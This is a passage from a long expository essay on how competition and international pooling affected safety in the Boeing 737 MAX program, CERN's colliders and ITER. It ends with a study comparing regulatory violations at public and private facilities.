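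The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll to 346.

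### What the rivalry explains

The House committee found signs of schedule and cost pressure throughout the program. Managers kept a conference-room clock counting down to major milestones. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics. The next year managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because airlines might have had to train pilots in simulators.

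One of the main selling points of the 737 MAX was that existing 737 pilots could move to it without simulator training, which saved airlines money. Boeing's wish to avoid that training also affected what it told people about MCAS. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not report the result to the FAA or to airlines, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

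Competition from Airbus clearly explains why Boeing gave up its plan for a new aircraft in 2011, and it helps explain the tight schedule and the resistance to extra training. The case for blaming competition for the crashes is much weaker. Boeing could have connected MCAS to both sensors and told pilots about it without losing many sales. Airbus faced the same competition and also put bigger engines on an older design, but its engineers had more room under the wing.

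Boeing also had money to spend on safety. Between 2013 and 2019 it paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, according to research the committee cites. Many current and former employees told the committee that financial targets had been displacing engineering judgment since Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after battery fires, and investigators found mistaken safety assumptions and weak oversight much like those they later found in the 737 MAX. So the rivalry seems to have pushed a company with a weakening safety culture to take shortcuts that a better-run one might have refused.

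In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, told his boss that the military would halt production if it had safety problems like those he was seeing. By Pierson's account, his boss replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson was right to ask for a halt, but the wartime bomb factories rarely halted production, even though they also made no profit.

### A floor under safety

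Despite this competition, flying became very safe. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while making more than 10 million flights a year. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Better engines, instruments and training contributed, and so did industry rules that made it difficult to gain an advantage by being less safe.

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a government authority certifies that its design meets published standards. The standards are similar across countries and apply equally to Boeing and Airbus. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, certification is a minimum safety level. Suppose again that the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, which limited the leader to a safety level of s = 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the rival could win with any safety level below 0.8. A minimum of 0.9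 removes that option, so the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The two companies still compete, but mainly over fuel use, price and comfort.

The rule works only if the regulator can tell how safe a design is. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check some work on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything. On the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. An internal FAA review after the first crash still concluded that the aircraft complied with the regulations, so either the minimum standard was too low in places or the FAA was not measuring what mattered.

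Public accident investigation provides a second check. Under international rules dating from the years after the Second World War, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, the country that designed the aircraft takes part, and the purpose is to prevent another accident. Investigators normally publish their findings, so Airbus's engineers can learn from Boeing's crashes and Boeing's from Airbus's. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates accidents and can criticize both the FAA and manufacturers. Competing aircraft makers share such lessons because governments require it, whereas secrecy kept the Soviet plutonium plants from sharing theirs even though the plants had a single owner.

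The system also has more than one regulator. After the second crash, in Ethiopia, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019. But investigation had come too late for the passengers on that flight. Investigation depends on accidents for its lessons, which suits aviation because the industry can correct its mistake after each crash, terrible though it is. It would protect people much less from a technology whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

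Safety failures are also expensive for aircraft makers, because airlines and the public find out about them. By January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the two crashes at nearly $19 billion, several times the expected savings from not designing a new aircraft. The company connected MCAS to both sensors and dropped its opposition to simulator training. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers the following month.

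The FAA later limited Boeing's production rate directly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025, when it raised the cap to 42. Airbus faced no such cap on the A320neo, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to speed up but needed the FAA's permission to do so.

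## CERN: shared machines and rivalry for discovery

Unlike Airbus, which pooled the work of companies that wanted to sell aircraft, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money from governments that expect no product from it. Physicists use its machines to smash particles together and find out what matter is made of. They have still raced other laboratories, and sometimes each other, for much of CERN's history, which suggests that profit is not the main cause of haste.

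### A laboratory without secrets

In February 1952 ten European states agreed to plan a shared laboratory, according to CVCE (2012), an archive on European integration. CERN had twelve founding member states and now has 25 members.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each member state to contribute in proportion to its average national income over the latest three years with available figures, unless the governing council caps or adjusts its share. Each state has one vote whatever it pays, and staff may not take instructions from any government. Unlike the Airbus arrangement, the convention gives no country a fixed part of the work.

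The convention also says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Governments accepted these terms partly because they gave up little by doing so. Accelerators were too expensive for most European countries to build alone after the war, and high-energy collisions had no known use in weapons or commercial products. Members could withhold any information that they thought affected their security. Britain and France developed their atomic bombs outside CERN.

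CERN is weak evidence that rivals will pool work they consider vital, because its members were not competing for money or military power in the field they shared. CERN remained open when its work turned out to have a commercial use. The World Wide Web began there in 1989, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the Web's software for free.

### Hurrying for the W and Z

By 1976 physicists expected to find two kinds of particles, the W and the Z, which carry the weak force behind some radioactive decay. CERN was planning a large new collider that could study them, but it would take many years to build. To find them sooner, the physicist Carlo Rubbia proposed converting an accelerator that CERN was just finishing so that it collided protons with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts.

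Most accelerator experts thought the plan had only a small chance of working. Managers had already rejected other colliders that could be built quickly because these might delay the large one. Darriulat (2004), in *The W and Z particles*, says it helped Rubbia's case that he would probably take his idea to Fermilab, an American laboratory near Chicago, if CERN refused it. The threat sped up CERN's decision even though Fermilab's accelerator was not yet working well enough to use the idea. Wartime fear of Germany had likewise made people hurry even though Germany was not close to succeeding.

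CERN still tested the riskiest part first. The antiprotons had to form a narrow, dense beam, and a small experiment showed in June 1978 that the method for concentrating them worked. CERN approved the first detector, UA1, only after that result. It approved a second, UA2, six months later.

According to CERN's *The end of the alphabet*, converting the accelerator took three years. UA1 had about 130 physicists and weighed 2,000 tonnes, while UA2 had about 50 physicists and was a tenth of the size. Both found the W in early 1983. According to CERN Courier, CERN announced UA1's discovery of the Z on June 1, and in July UA2's spokesman, Darriulat, reported that his group had also seen at least four good examples.

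Despite pressure to publish sooner, UA2 waited for another run and more data, and its paper on the Z came out nearly two months after UA1's. Darriulat says they wanted "to behave as if we were the only experiment", though he admits that the pressure almost made them overreact. Like the federally funded protein scientists, UA2's physicists also had less to gain from being first and took more time. Everyone in UA2 expected the credit to go to Rubbia and the accelerator physicist Simon van der Meer, who shared the Nobel Prize in 1984.

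### The collider that Congress canceled

The United States answered CERN with the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometer ring in Texas. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, describes it as a deliberate attempt by the Reagan administration to restore American leadership in particle physics. It would have produced collisions with an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV). CERN was already building a 27-kilometer tunnel for another collider and planned to use it for a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach 14 TeV.

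Rivalry made it harder to shrink the American project. In late 1989 its designers found they needed roughly $2 billion more to reduce the risk of poor performance. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior physicist, suggested cutting the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of his colleagues feared that a weaker machine might miss the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery would confirm the theory of how other particles get their mass. Riordan thinks politics mattered too, because a smaller collider would have given Congress a reason to ask why Americans did not join the LHC instead.

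The goal of American leadership also made it hard to find partners, since other countries would have been junior members. Congress canceled the collider in October 1993. It had spent over $2 billion on the project, which was first estimated to cost around $4 billion, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993).

CERN had financial trouble as well, but it responded by bringing in more countries. Before the LHC got final approval in 1996, Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States had promised money or equipment. The LHC's cost later rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and the council dealt with an overrun in 2001 without stopping the work. CERN did not have to win a vote in a national legislature every year to survive. Riordan also credits its experienced staff and its practice of reusing old machines, so pooling was only part of the reason the LHC survived.

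The partnership probably lowered enmity, in the sense used in race models. The United States contributed $531 million to the LHC and its detectors, and hundreds of American physicists joined the experiments. A Fermilab physicist might have preferred to find the Higgs at Fermilab, but could still share in the discovery if CERN found it first.

### A bad joint in the tunnel

The LHC sent its first protons around the ring on September 10, 2008. Nine days later, an electrical fault wrecked part of the machine.

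The ring uses superconducting magnets, whose cables carry very large currents without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them extremely cold. Soldered joints connect the cables of neighboring magnets. CERN's technical task force, which published its full report in 2009, traced the accident to one of about 10,000 such joints:

1. Engineers were testing the magnets in the last of the ring's eight sectors, with no protons in the machine. They raised the current toward 9,300 amperes.
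2. One joint had a resistance of about 220 billionths of an ohm, several hundred times the normal value. At 8,700 amperes, that produces about 17 watts of heat, enough to stop a badly cooled joint from superconducting.
3. The joint failed and an electric arc formed, which burned through the wall holding the liquid helium.
4. The helium warmed and expanded into the insulating space around the magnets about ten times faster than the safety valves could release it. The pressure tore heavy magnets from their supports.

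About six tonnes of helium escaped. Helium can suffocate people by displacing the air, but nobody was in the tunnel. CERN said its safety procedures had worked and no one had been at risk. It later set up a separate task force on the safety of people underground.

The first estimates of the damage were too optimistic. In October 2008, Physics World reported that CERN might have to repair up to 29 magnets and could restart in 2009 at full energy. By January, CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009) gave summer as the restart date. CERN removed 53 magnets for repair or replacement, and protons did not circulate again until November 20, 2009, fourteen months after the accident.

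The task force found that temperature records from a 7,000-ampere test a few days before the accident showed unexplained heating of roughly 10 watts near the bad joint. No one had been looking for such a warning, and the protection system was not sensitive enough to catch the fault. CERN added far more sensitive detectors and larger relief valves.

The task force's job was to explain an engineering failure, and it neither identified nor ruled out schedule pressure or rivalry as a cause. CERN had finished testing seven sectors before September 10, but it sent protons through the eighth before fully testing it. This apparent haste probably made no difference, because the same test a month earlier would have overheated the same joint. A stronger criticism is that CERN had designed its safety valves for a much smaller leak. The investigators were mostly CERN staff, and no independent regulator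 had to approve the restart.

### Half the energy

Further tests revealed other imperfect joints around the ring. CERN chose to run the machine at 3.5 TeV per beam, half the design value, and repair the joints later. The alternatives were to spend another year or more rebuilding them before restarting, or to run at full energy and accept the risk.

Fermilab was using its own collider, the Tevatron, to look for the Higgs, and the accident had given it extra time. In February 2009 its physicists put their chance of finding the particle first at 50% or better. CERN therefore had a reason to restart quickly, but it restarted cautiously, at half energy.

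The rivalry soon ended. In early January 2011 the US government declined to pay for three more years of the Tevatron, which closed that September. Three weeks after the decision, CERN postponed its big repair by a year to keep looking for the Higgs through 2012. By then it had no outside competitor to beat, but its physicists thought they were close and did not want to stop. Although CERN delayed the repair to pursue a discovery, it still limited the energy, raising it only slightly, to 4 TeV per beam. CERN rebuilt the joints between 2013 and 2015, and the LHC has since run at up to 6.8 TeV per beam, just below its design energy of 7 TeV.

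### Two detectors, one discovery

CERN used two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to look for the Higgs boson in collisions from the same accelerator. Each had about 3,000 scientists and its own design, software and leaders. The materials for each detector cost about 500 million Swiss francs, but having two meant that each group could expose the other's mistakes.

The Higgs decays almost at once. Physicists look for it by adding up the energies of the particles it leaves behind and checking whether more events than expected cluster at one mass. Ordinary collisions produce similar particles, so the analysts need rules for which events to count. If they can see a small bump in the data while choosing these rules, they may unintentionally adjust the rules in ways that enlarge the bump.

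Physicists prevent this by blinding their analyses. They hide the data where a signal might appear, settle their analysis rules using simulations and other data, and only then look at the hidden data. In December 2011, ATLAS and CMS both reported hints of a particle with a mass of around 125 GeV (billion electronvolts), roughly 133 times that of a proton. They then blinded key parts of their analyses of the 2012 data and looked at the hidden data that June.

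On July 4, 2012, both groups announced a signal at or very close to the field's usual standard for a discovery, which is an excess that chance alone would produce only about once in 3.5 million tries. Two days earlier, Fermilab had published its final Tevatron results, which also showed an excess in that mass range, but one that chance alone would produce about once in 550 tries.

Competition improved this work because of how CERN organized it. Neither group could win by publishing a sloppy result, since the other would soon contradict it. Each officially kept its results from the other until they were ready. This was a kind of compartmentalization, but it lasted only a few months and ended in publication. The groups also had no reason to neglect the safety of the accelerator they shared, because its own staff decided when it was safe to run.

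Even a result seen by two detectors can be wrong. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both saw a small excess that might have been a new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs. Theorists wrote some 500 papers about it. By August 2016 both groups had much more data, and the excess was gone. A second detector also can't reveal a bad joint in the accelerator, because both detectors depend on the same accelerator.

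### When a safety argument might be wrong

Before the LHC started, some people worried that its collisions might destroy the Earth, for example by making a tiny black hole that would grow. CERN published studies of these dangers in 2003 and June 2008.

The main argument for the LHC's safety is that similar collisions happen naturally and have not destroyed the Earth. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the planet for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. The 2008 review calculated that they had already caused as many such collisions here as about a hundred thousand LHC programs would.

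This argument has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might fly through the Earth, whereas something made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. Such stars have survived for a very long time, so the reviewers concluded that the LHC was safe.

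Toby Ord, who also studied the atomic bomb program, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument gives the risk only if the argument is sound. The full probability of a disaster X also has to include the possibility that the argument A is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake. If the risk in that case is one in 10,000, the possibility of a mistake adds one in 10 million to the total risk. The total is then about a hundred times the argument's figure, and making the argument's calculation more precise would barely change it. Scientists do make such mistakes, as Castle Bravo showed.

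This does not show that the LHC was dangerous. A flaw in the argument would not make a disaster likely, and nobody knows how large the risk would be in that case. Separate arguments also help, because all of them would have to fail for the safety case to fail, and the evidence from cosmic rays depends less on unproven theory than most calculations do. But Ord and his co-authors are right that a very small risk estimate can't be more reliable than the reasoning behind it.

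CERN handled the question of LHC safety much better than the Manhattan Project handled atmospheric ignition, because it published its reasoning and critics could challenge it. But CERN employed four of the 2008 review's five authors. A committee of mostly outside scientists that advises CERN's council endorsed the review, but no outside body was responsible for deciding whether the machine could start. A US federal court dismissed a lawsuit against the LHC that September for lack of jurisdiction. CERN had two rival teams to check a discovery, and it could have assigned a similar team to look for flaws in its safety case.

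### The next ring

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometers around. In May 2026 its council voted unanimously for a strategy that makes the first version of this machine the preferred successor to the LHC (CERN Courier, 2026). The council has not yet approved construction and aims to decide by 2028.

The project would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion) and could start taking data around 2045 (Feder, 2026, *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions*). CERN's budget falls several billion francs short. Private donors have pledged $1 billion, the first such gifts to a major CERN project, and the European Union's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 includes €3 billion, according to slides from China's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP, 2026). Germany, the largest contributor, questions whether the plan is affordable, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger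 des LHC* (2026).

The 2028 deadline exists mainly because the LHC will close in 2041 and CERN wants to avoid a long gap in which physicists would have no large collider and students might leave the field. Competitors have little to do with it. Prestige is still a motive, though. CERN (2026) presents the new ring as a way of "maintaining Europe's leadership in the field", which is close to the reason the Reagan administration gave for its own collider.

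China had planned a similar ring, 100 kilometers around. Scientific American reported earlier that China hoped to build it for $5 billion, before Europe built its own. But China left the collider out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. In CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025), project leader Wang Yifang said he would submit it again in 2030 unless CERN's collider had been approved by then, in which case his team would give up its own and ask to join. Chinese physicists apparently care more about having such a machine than about who owns it, though they would still need their government's permission to take part.

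Fabiola Gianotti, then head of CERN, called China's decision to drop its collider an "opportunity", because China would probably have started building first. But local opponents of CERN's ring argued that China would not have dropped the project if the science were worth the money, according to Taipei Times (2025).

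## ITER: a joint project that became very slow

The governments building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, agreed to contribute mostly finished parts, whereas CERN collects money from its members and decides how to spend it. ITER has no product to sell and no military use that would rush its builders, so they should have had plenty of time to be careful. They first planned to start the reactor in 2016 and now expect to start it in 2035.

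### Parts from seven members

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. That tenfold gain would show that fusion can work on an industrial scale, but ITER will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the plant may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run.

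Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev launched the idea for ITER in 1985. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The European Union, as host, covers 45.5% of the construction cost, and the other six members cover 9.1% each. According to NEI Magazine, the members contribute little cash and instead supply components, systems or buildings. Each member has a procurement office, called a domestic agency, which is legally independent of the central ITER Organization.

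The members split the work so that each could gain experience of building a fusion reactor. They even divided single components. For example, for the part at the bottom of the chamber that takes the most intense heat, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and the frames, Russia makes the domes between them, and a Chinese group assembles the parts.

This did spread know-how. The magnets needed hundreds of tonnes of a superconducting wire, and the whole world had been making only about 15 tonnes a year. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that nine suppliers in six member countries produced almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. Pietro Barabaschi has led the ITER Organization since 2022.

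### Nineteen more years

| Plan | First operation | Full deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2016 | |
| Plans of 2008 to 2010 | 2018 or 2019 | |
| 2016 plan | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 plan | 2035 | 2039 |

The last two rows are not quite comparable. Slides by Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, describe the 2016 plan as a rush to produce any "symbolic" plasma. Under the 2024 plan, ITER will install more of the equipment first so that it can begin with useful research. The first date therefore moved by ten years and the full-fuel date by only four. ITER expects to reach its tenfold gain in 2044.

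The cost is less clear. The first estimate was €5.9 billion. In May 2026 the European Parliament's research service put construction at €18 billion to €22 billion (EPRS, 2026). But the European Court of Auditors had already estimated Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026). The two estimates must cover different things, since Europe pays less than half of the construction cost.

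ITER's cost is hard to determine partly because members contribute components as well as money. ITER keeps its accounts in a virtual currency, and each member calculates what its own contribution costs. In 2014 the US Energy Department had two estimates for the US share, $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. GAO found that the department could not set a firm budget, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule.

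### Nobody in charge

The steel vacuum vessel is an example of how the arrangement caused delay. It has nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 meters high. The members assigned seven to Europe and two to South Korea. The two manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances, and each had to build its own test pieces. The ITER Organization still had to fit their sectors together.

A change to one sector affected the components around it, so the Organization, the members and their suppliers had to negotiate every change. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, described an "almost endless to-and-fro" that had already cost tens of millions of euros (*Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*). In 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors.

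Nobody could settle such arguments. The director-general could not give orders to the domestic agencies, and each of his deputies also officially represented a member. He had no reserve fund, so any unexpected problem started a dispute over who should pay. A large building for making ring-shaped magnets up to 24 meters across was completed in December 2011, but it went unused for more than three years because contracts for tools were late.

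The ITER agreement requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 review, and his team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the team described ITER's leaders as weak and lacking urgency. ITER had no valid schedule. Its official completion date was still 2019, although 2023 was widely considered more realistic.

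An Indian team had already made many of these complaints in 2011. Madia's team told ITER's council, on which the member governments sit, to start acting like a board of directors. The team also recommended a new director-general and far fewer senior managers. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) lists another of its recommendations, to instill a nuclear safety culture. It is surprising that a reactor project lacked one seven years after its founding, and this suggests that caution had not caused the slow pace.

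National politics affected appointments too. Japan was allowed to choose the first two directors-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor. The second, Osamu Motojima, said he sometimes could not choose the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. The council's chairman replied that Motojima had the power to choose them but had not always resisted political pressure.

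Delays also led to further delays. The American government asked Congress for $150 million for ITER in fiscal 2015, down from the $199 million it received the year before, and an Energy Department official cited the lack of a schedule to justify the amount. The head of the American ITER office said the smaller budget would make the schedule slip further.

Bigot took the job on the condition that he have authority over the whole project. He brought the heads of the domestic agencies onto a board that met at least monthly and set up joint teams for technical problems. These reforms were sensible, but they came after the members had divided up the vessel, and reversing that would have cost too much. By 2020 ITER's leaders were warning that the machine could not start in 2025, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*.

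Barabaschi, who worked on ITER's design in the 1990s, says in ITER's *Pietro Barabaschi has a message* (2026) that once there was a machine to build, "too much deference to collaboration slowed execution".

### A regulator says no

Tritium is radioactive, and neutrons from fusion will make the machine radioactive too. The members agreed that ITER would obey French safety law, so the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, could stop the work. ASN set hold points, which are stages that ITER may not pass without ASN's permission. One covers welding the vessel's sectors together, which would be very hard to undo.

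ITER asked for permission in February 2021. ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused it on January 25, 2022, in a letter published as ASN's *Iter INB no 174* (2022). His reasons included these:

- The first two sectors did not have the right dimensions, so the planned methods of welding them and inspecting the welds might not work.
- ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could keep people's exposure within limits.
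- ITER had not finished designing its radiation shielding. Shielding is heavy, so ITER could not yet prove that the concrete slab under the reactor would bear the load.

The slab shows how design changes add up. ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 on the understanding that ITER would check the weight of the equipment before installing it. ITER kept changing the design, and its calculations had not been updated to match. They also left out existing damage, such as gaps between the slab and some of the bearings that protect it from earthquakes. Doroszczuk recommended a thorough design review with outside help and urged ITER not to do anything hard to reverse with the misshapen sectors.

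In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ITER's head of safety, Perrier (2022), called such holds a customary part of licensing and said this one had not affected the schedule. He also announced that ITER would lower its first completed module, a vessel sector with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit within weeks. ITER did so but later had to remove the module.

The reason was a second defect, in the thermal shield that keeps heat away from the magnets. About 23 kilometers of cooling pipe run along the shield's panels, and inspectors found leaks in the pipes that ITER traced to corrosion cracks. ITER had been considering repairing the misshapen sector inside the pit, but nobody could fix the pipes without taking the module apart. The director-general said in ITER's *Machine assembly* that there was "no other solution but to remove it."

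Welders rebuilt the edges of the sectors with extra metal, and machinists cut them to the right shape. Contractors replaced the damaged pipes with ones made of more resistant steel, which took from 2023 until July 2026. Assembly restarted in 2024. In late November 2026 ITER installed the seventh of its nine modules, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the other two.

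ITER now plans to put all nine modules in place before welding any of them together. In 2025 it was still preparing one of the two safety files the regulator required before welding could start.

ITER's 2024 plan made other changes that put caution first. ITER changed the chamber's lining from beryllium, which is toxic, to tungsten, although the plasma tolerates about a thousand times less tungsten than beryllium. It built a facility to test some of the giant magnets at low temperature before installing them. It also proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns at each stage to get permission for the next.

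The regulator has also been flexible. In April 2026 it exempted the vessel from rules for pressure equipment, which are based on conventional reactors, where pressure is the main load. In ITER's vessel, electromagnetic forces matter more. ITER (2026) said the exemption would save time and money without lowering quality.

### Who made caution possible?

In 2022, ITER's managers put a module with a known defect into the pit, even though no competitor was close to finishing a similar reactor. They had promised governments a start in 2025, and visible progress helped keep those governments paying. An outside regulator had to stop the managers from starting to weld, whereas in the race model a team without rivals chooses full safety.

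The lack of a rival probably helped ITER once the work had stopped. When Airbus's chief executive considered halting the A380 production line, his head of sales warned that customers would leave. ITER had no customers, and its members accepted a plan that added ten years to the first date. ITER's own inspectors also deserve some of the credit, because they found the leaking pipes.

Michel Claessens, ITER's spokesman from 2011 to 2015, describes an organization where raising problems was risky. In *ITER* (Claessens, 2021), a report he sent to European and French authorities, he accused the organization of silencing or firing employees who spoke honestly about the reactor. He says one nuclear expert lost her job a few days after a news story in which she discussed safety concerns about some of the materials. He also alleges that managers canceled fire protection in most of the nuclear buildings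 to save time, without telling ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator.

Claessens had a grievance because Bigot had dismissed him, and many of his sources are anonymous. But in 2018 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in favor of a head of personnel whom ITER had fired. Bigot's successor, Barabaschi, also confirmed the general picture. In an interview on ITER's website shortly before he took over in 2022, he said, "We need to stop hiding problems to our stakeholders and to ourselves". He wanted to get rid of the fear he saw in the project's reports. *When selling science misleads public* (2025), which repeats the accusation about dismissals, says the situation "is now over".

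A project without competitors can therefore still have a strong motive to hide bad news. ITER depended on seven governments that could cut its funding, and it had spent years telling them that the project was going well.

### Delay by choice and delay by accident

A delay is evidence for pooling only if somebody chose to wait in order to reduce a danger. The regulator's hold meets this standard, but the empty magnet building does not, because it made nobody safer. The repairs meet it only partly. Barabaschi chose to take the module out and fix it properly, but better coordination and quality control might have prevented the defects.

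Most of the delay seems to have been unintended. In 2014, ITER was already about four years behind its official schedule, and its leaders had given up on the 2025 target two years before ASN's refusal. In its 2022 annual report, ITER blamed the pandemic, late delivery of components that nobody had made before, and trouble assembling them.

A slow project can still be rushed. For years ITER missed dates, hurried toward symbolic milestones and then had to undo some of the work. It has become faster since it became more careful. It completed 30% more work in 2024 than in any earlier year, and it cut the time needed to prepare and install a module from 18 months in 2021 to about seven. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and below its planned spending. The current plan includes ten extra years, and the welding is still to come. Even so, these gains suggest that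 poor organization delayed ITER much more than caution did.

### The race outside

ITER includes most of the world's major powers, but it is only a partial consortium, since its members never promised to give up their own fusion programs. For decades this hardly mattered, because commercial fusion seemed too distant to race for. Investors now think it is close enough, and fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data cited in nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026).

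Governments have joined the race. France announced its own ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026, during a minister's visit to the ITER site (World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026)). The same month, Britain, which left ITER after Brexit, opened a £138 million tender for work on its planned STEP reactor (nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026)). On December 2 the European Commission presented its own strategy, with €154 million of initial funding for a partnership with industry. "We are here to win a global technology race," the commissioner for research said, as Feore reports.

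| Project | Announced target |
|---|---|
| BEST, a Chinese tokamak | Finish construction in 2027 (plan as of 2025) |
| Helion, an American company | Supply electricity to Microsoft from 2028 (agreed in 2023) |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company | Power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s (announced in 2024) |
| European Union | Two test facilities in the early 2030s, and by 2034 the rules and financing for commercial plants |
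| STEP, Britain | Prototype power plant by 2040 |

There is as much reason to doubt these dates as there was to doubt ITER's. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its site consumes. But even if only the Chinese project meets its date, an ITER member will have its own new tokamak years before the shared one starts.

Pooling may have helped to start this race. The members insisted on building parts at home so that their industries would learn, and those industries can now supply national programs and private companies. ITER also shares its knowledge with start-ups at yearly workshops. In Flamm and Wang's example from the chip industry, sharing the cost of early research made it worthwhile for both companies to enter a contest that neither would have entered otherwise. Something similar may have happened in fusion, though better magnets, better computers and AI's demand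 for electricity probably attracted investors too.

Barabaschi welcomes the competition. "It is not good to be the only game in town," he said in 2026, and he thought the improvement in ITER's work might be related to the growing number of private companies. The timing is consistent with that, but ITER also changed its director, schedule and dealings with the regulator in the same few years, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. Hurrying is less dangerous in fusion than in the nuclear weapons programs, because a fusion reactor cannot have a runaway chain reaction.

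## Does public ownership make dangerous work safer?

Mayak, Los Alamos and ITER differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much their owners affected their safety records. A fairer test is to compare public and private facilities that do the same job under the same rules. The United States has thousands of such facilities, including power plants, hospitals and waterworks.

Public ownership might make dangerous work safer, because an owner without a profit motive has less reason to cut corners when no shareholder profits from the savings. But it might also make facilities less careful, because public bodies are harder to punish. If a regulator fines a city waterworks, the residents it is trying to protect pay the fine, and it can hardly close the only water supply in town.

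### Violations and penalties

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue for the second hypothesis and test it. They argue that obeying the rules is also harder for public managers. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges. Public agencies also have allies who can get them exempted. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, but Congress then exempted the dam.

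For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro used federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public). For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities (89% public) that each served at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for each facility's characteristics and recent violations, for local poverty, income and unemployment, and for differences between states and years.

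| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air pollution law | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
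| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

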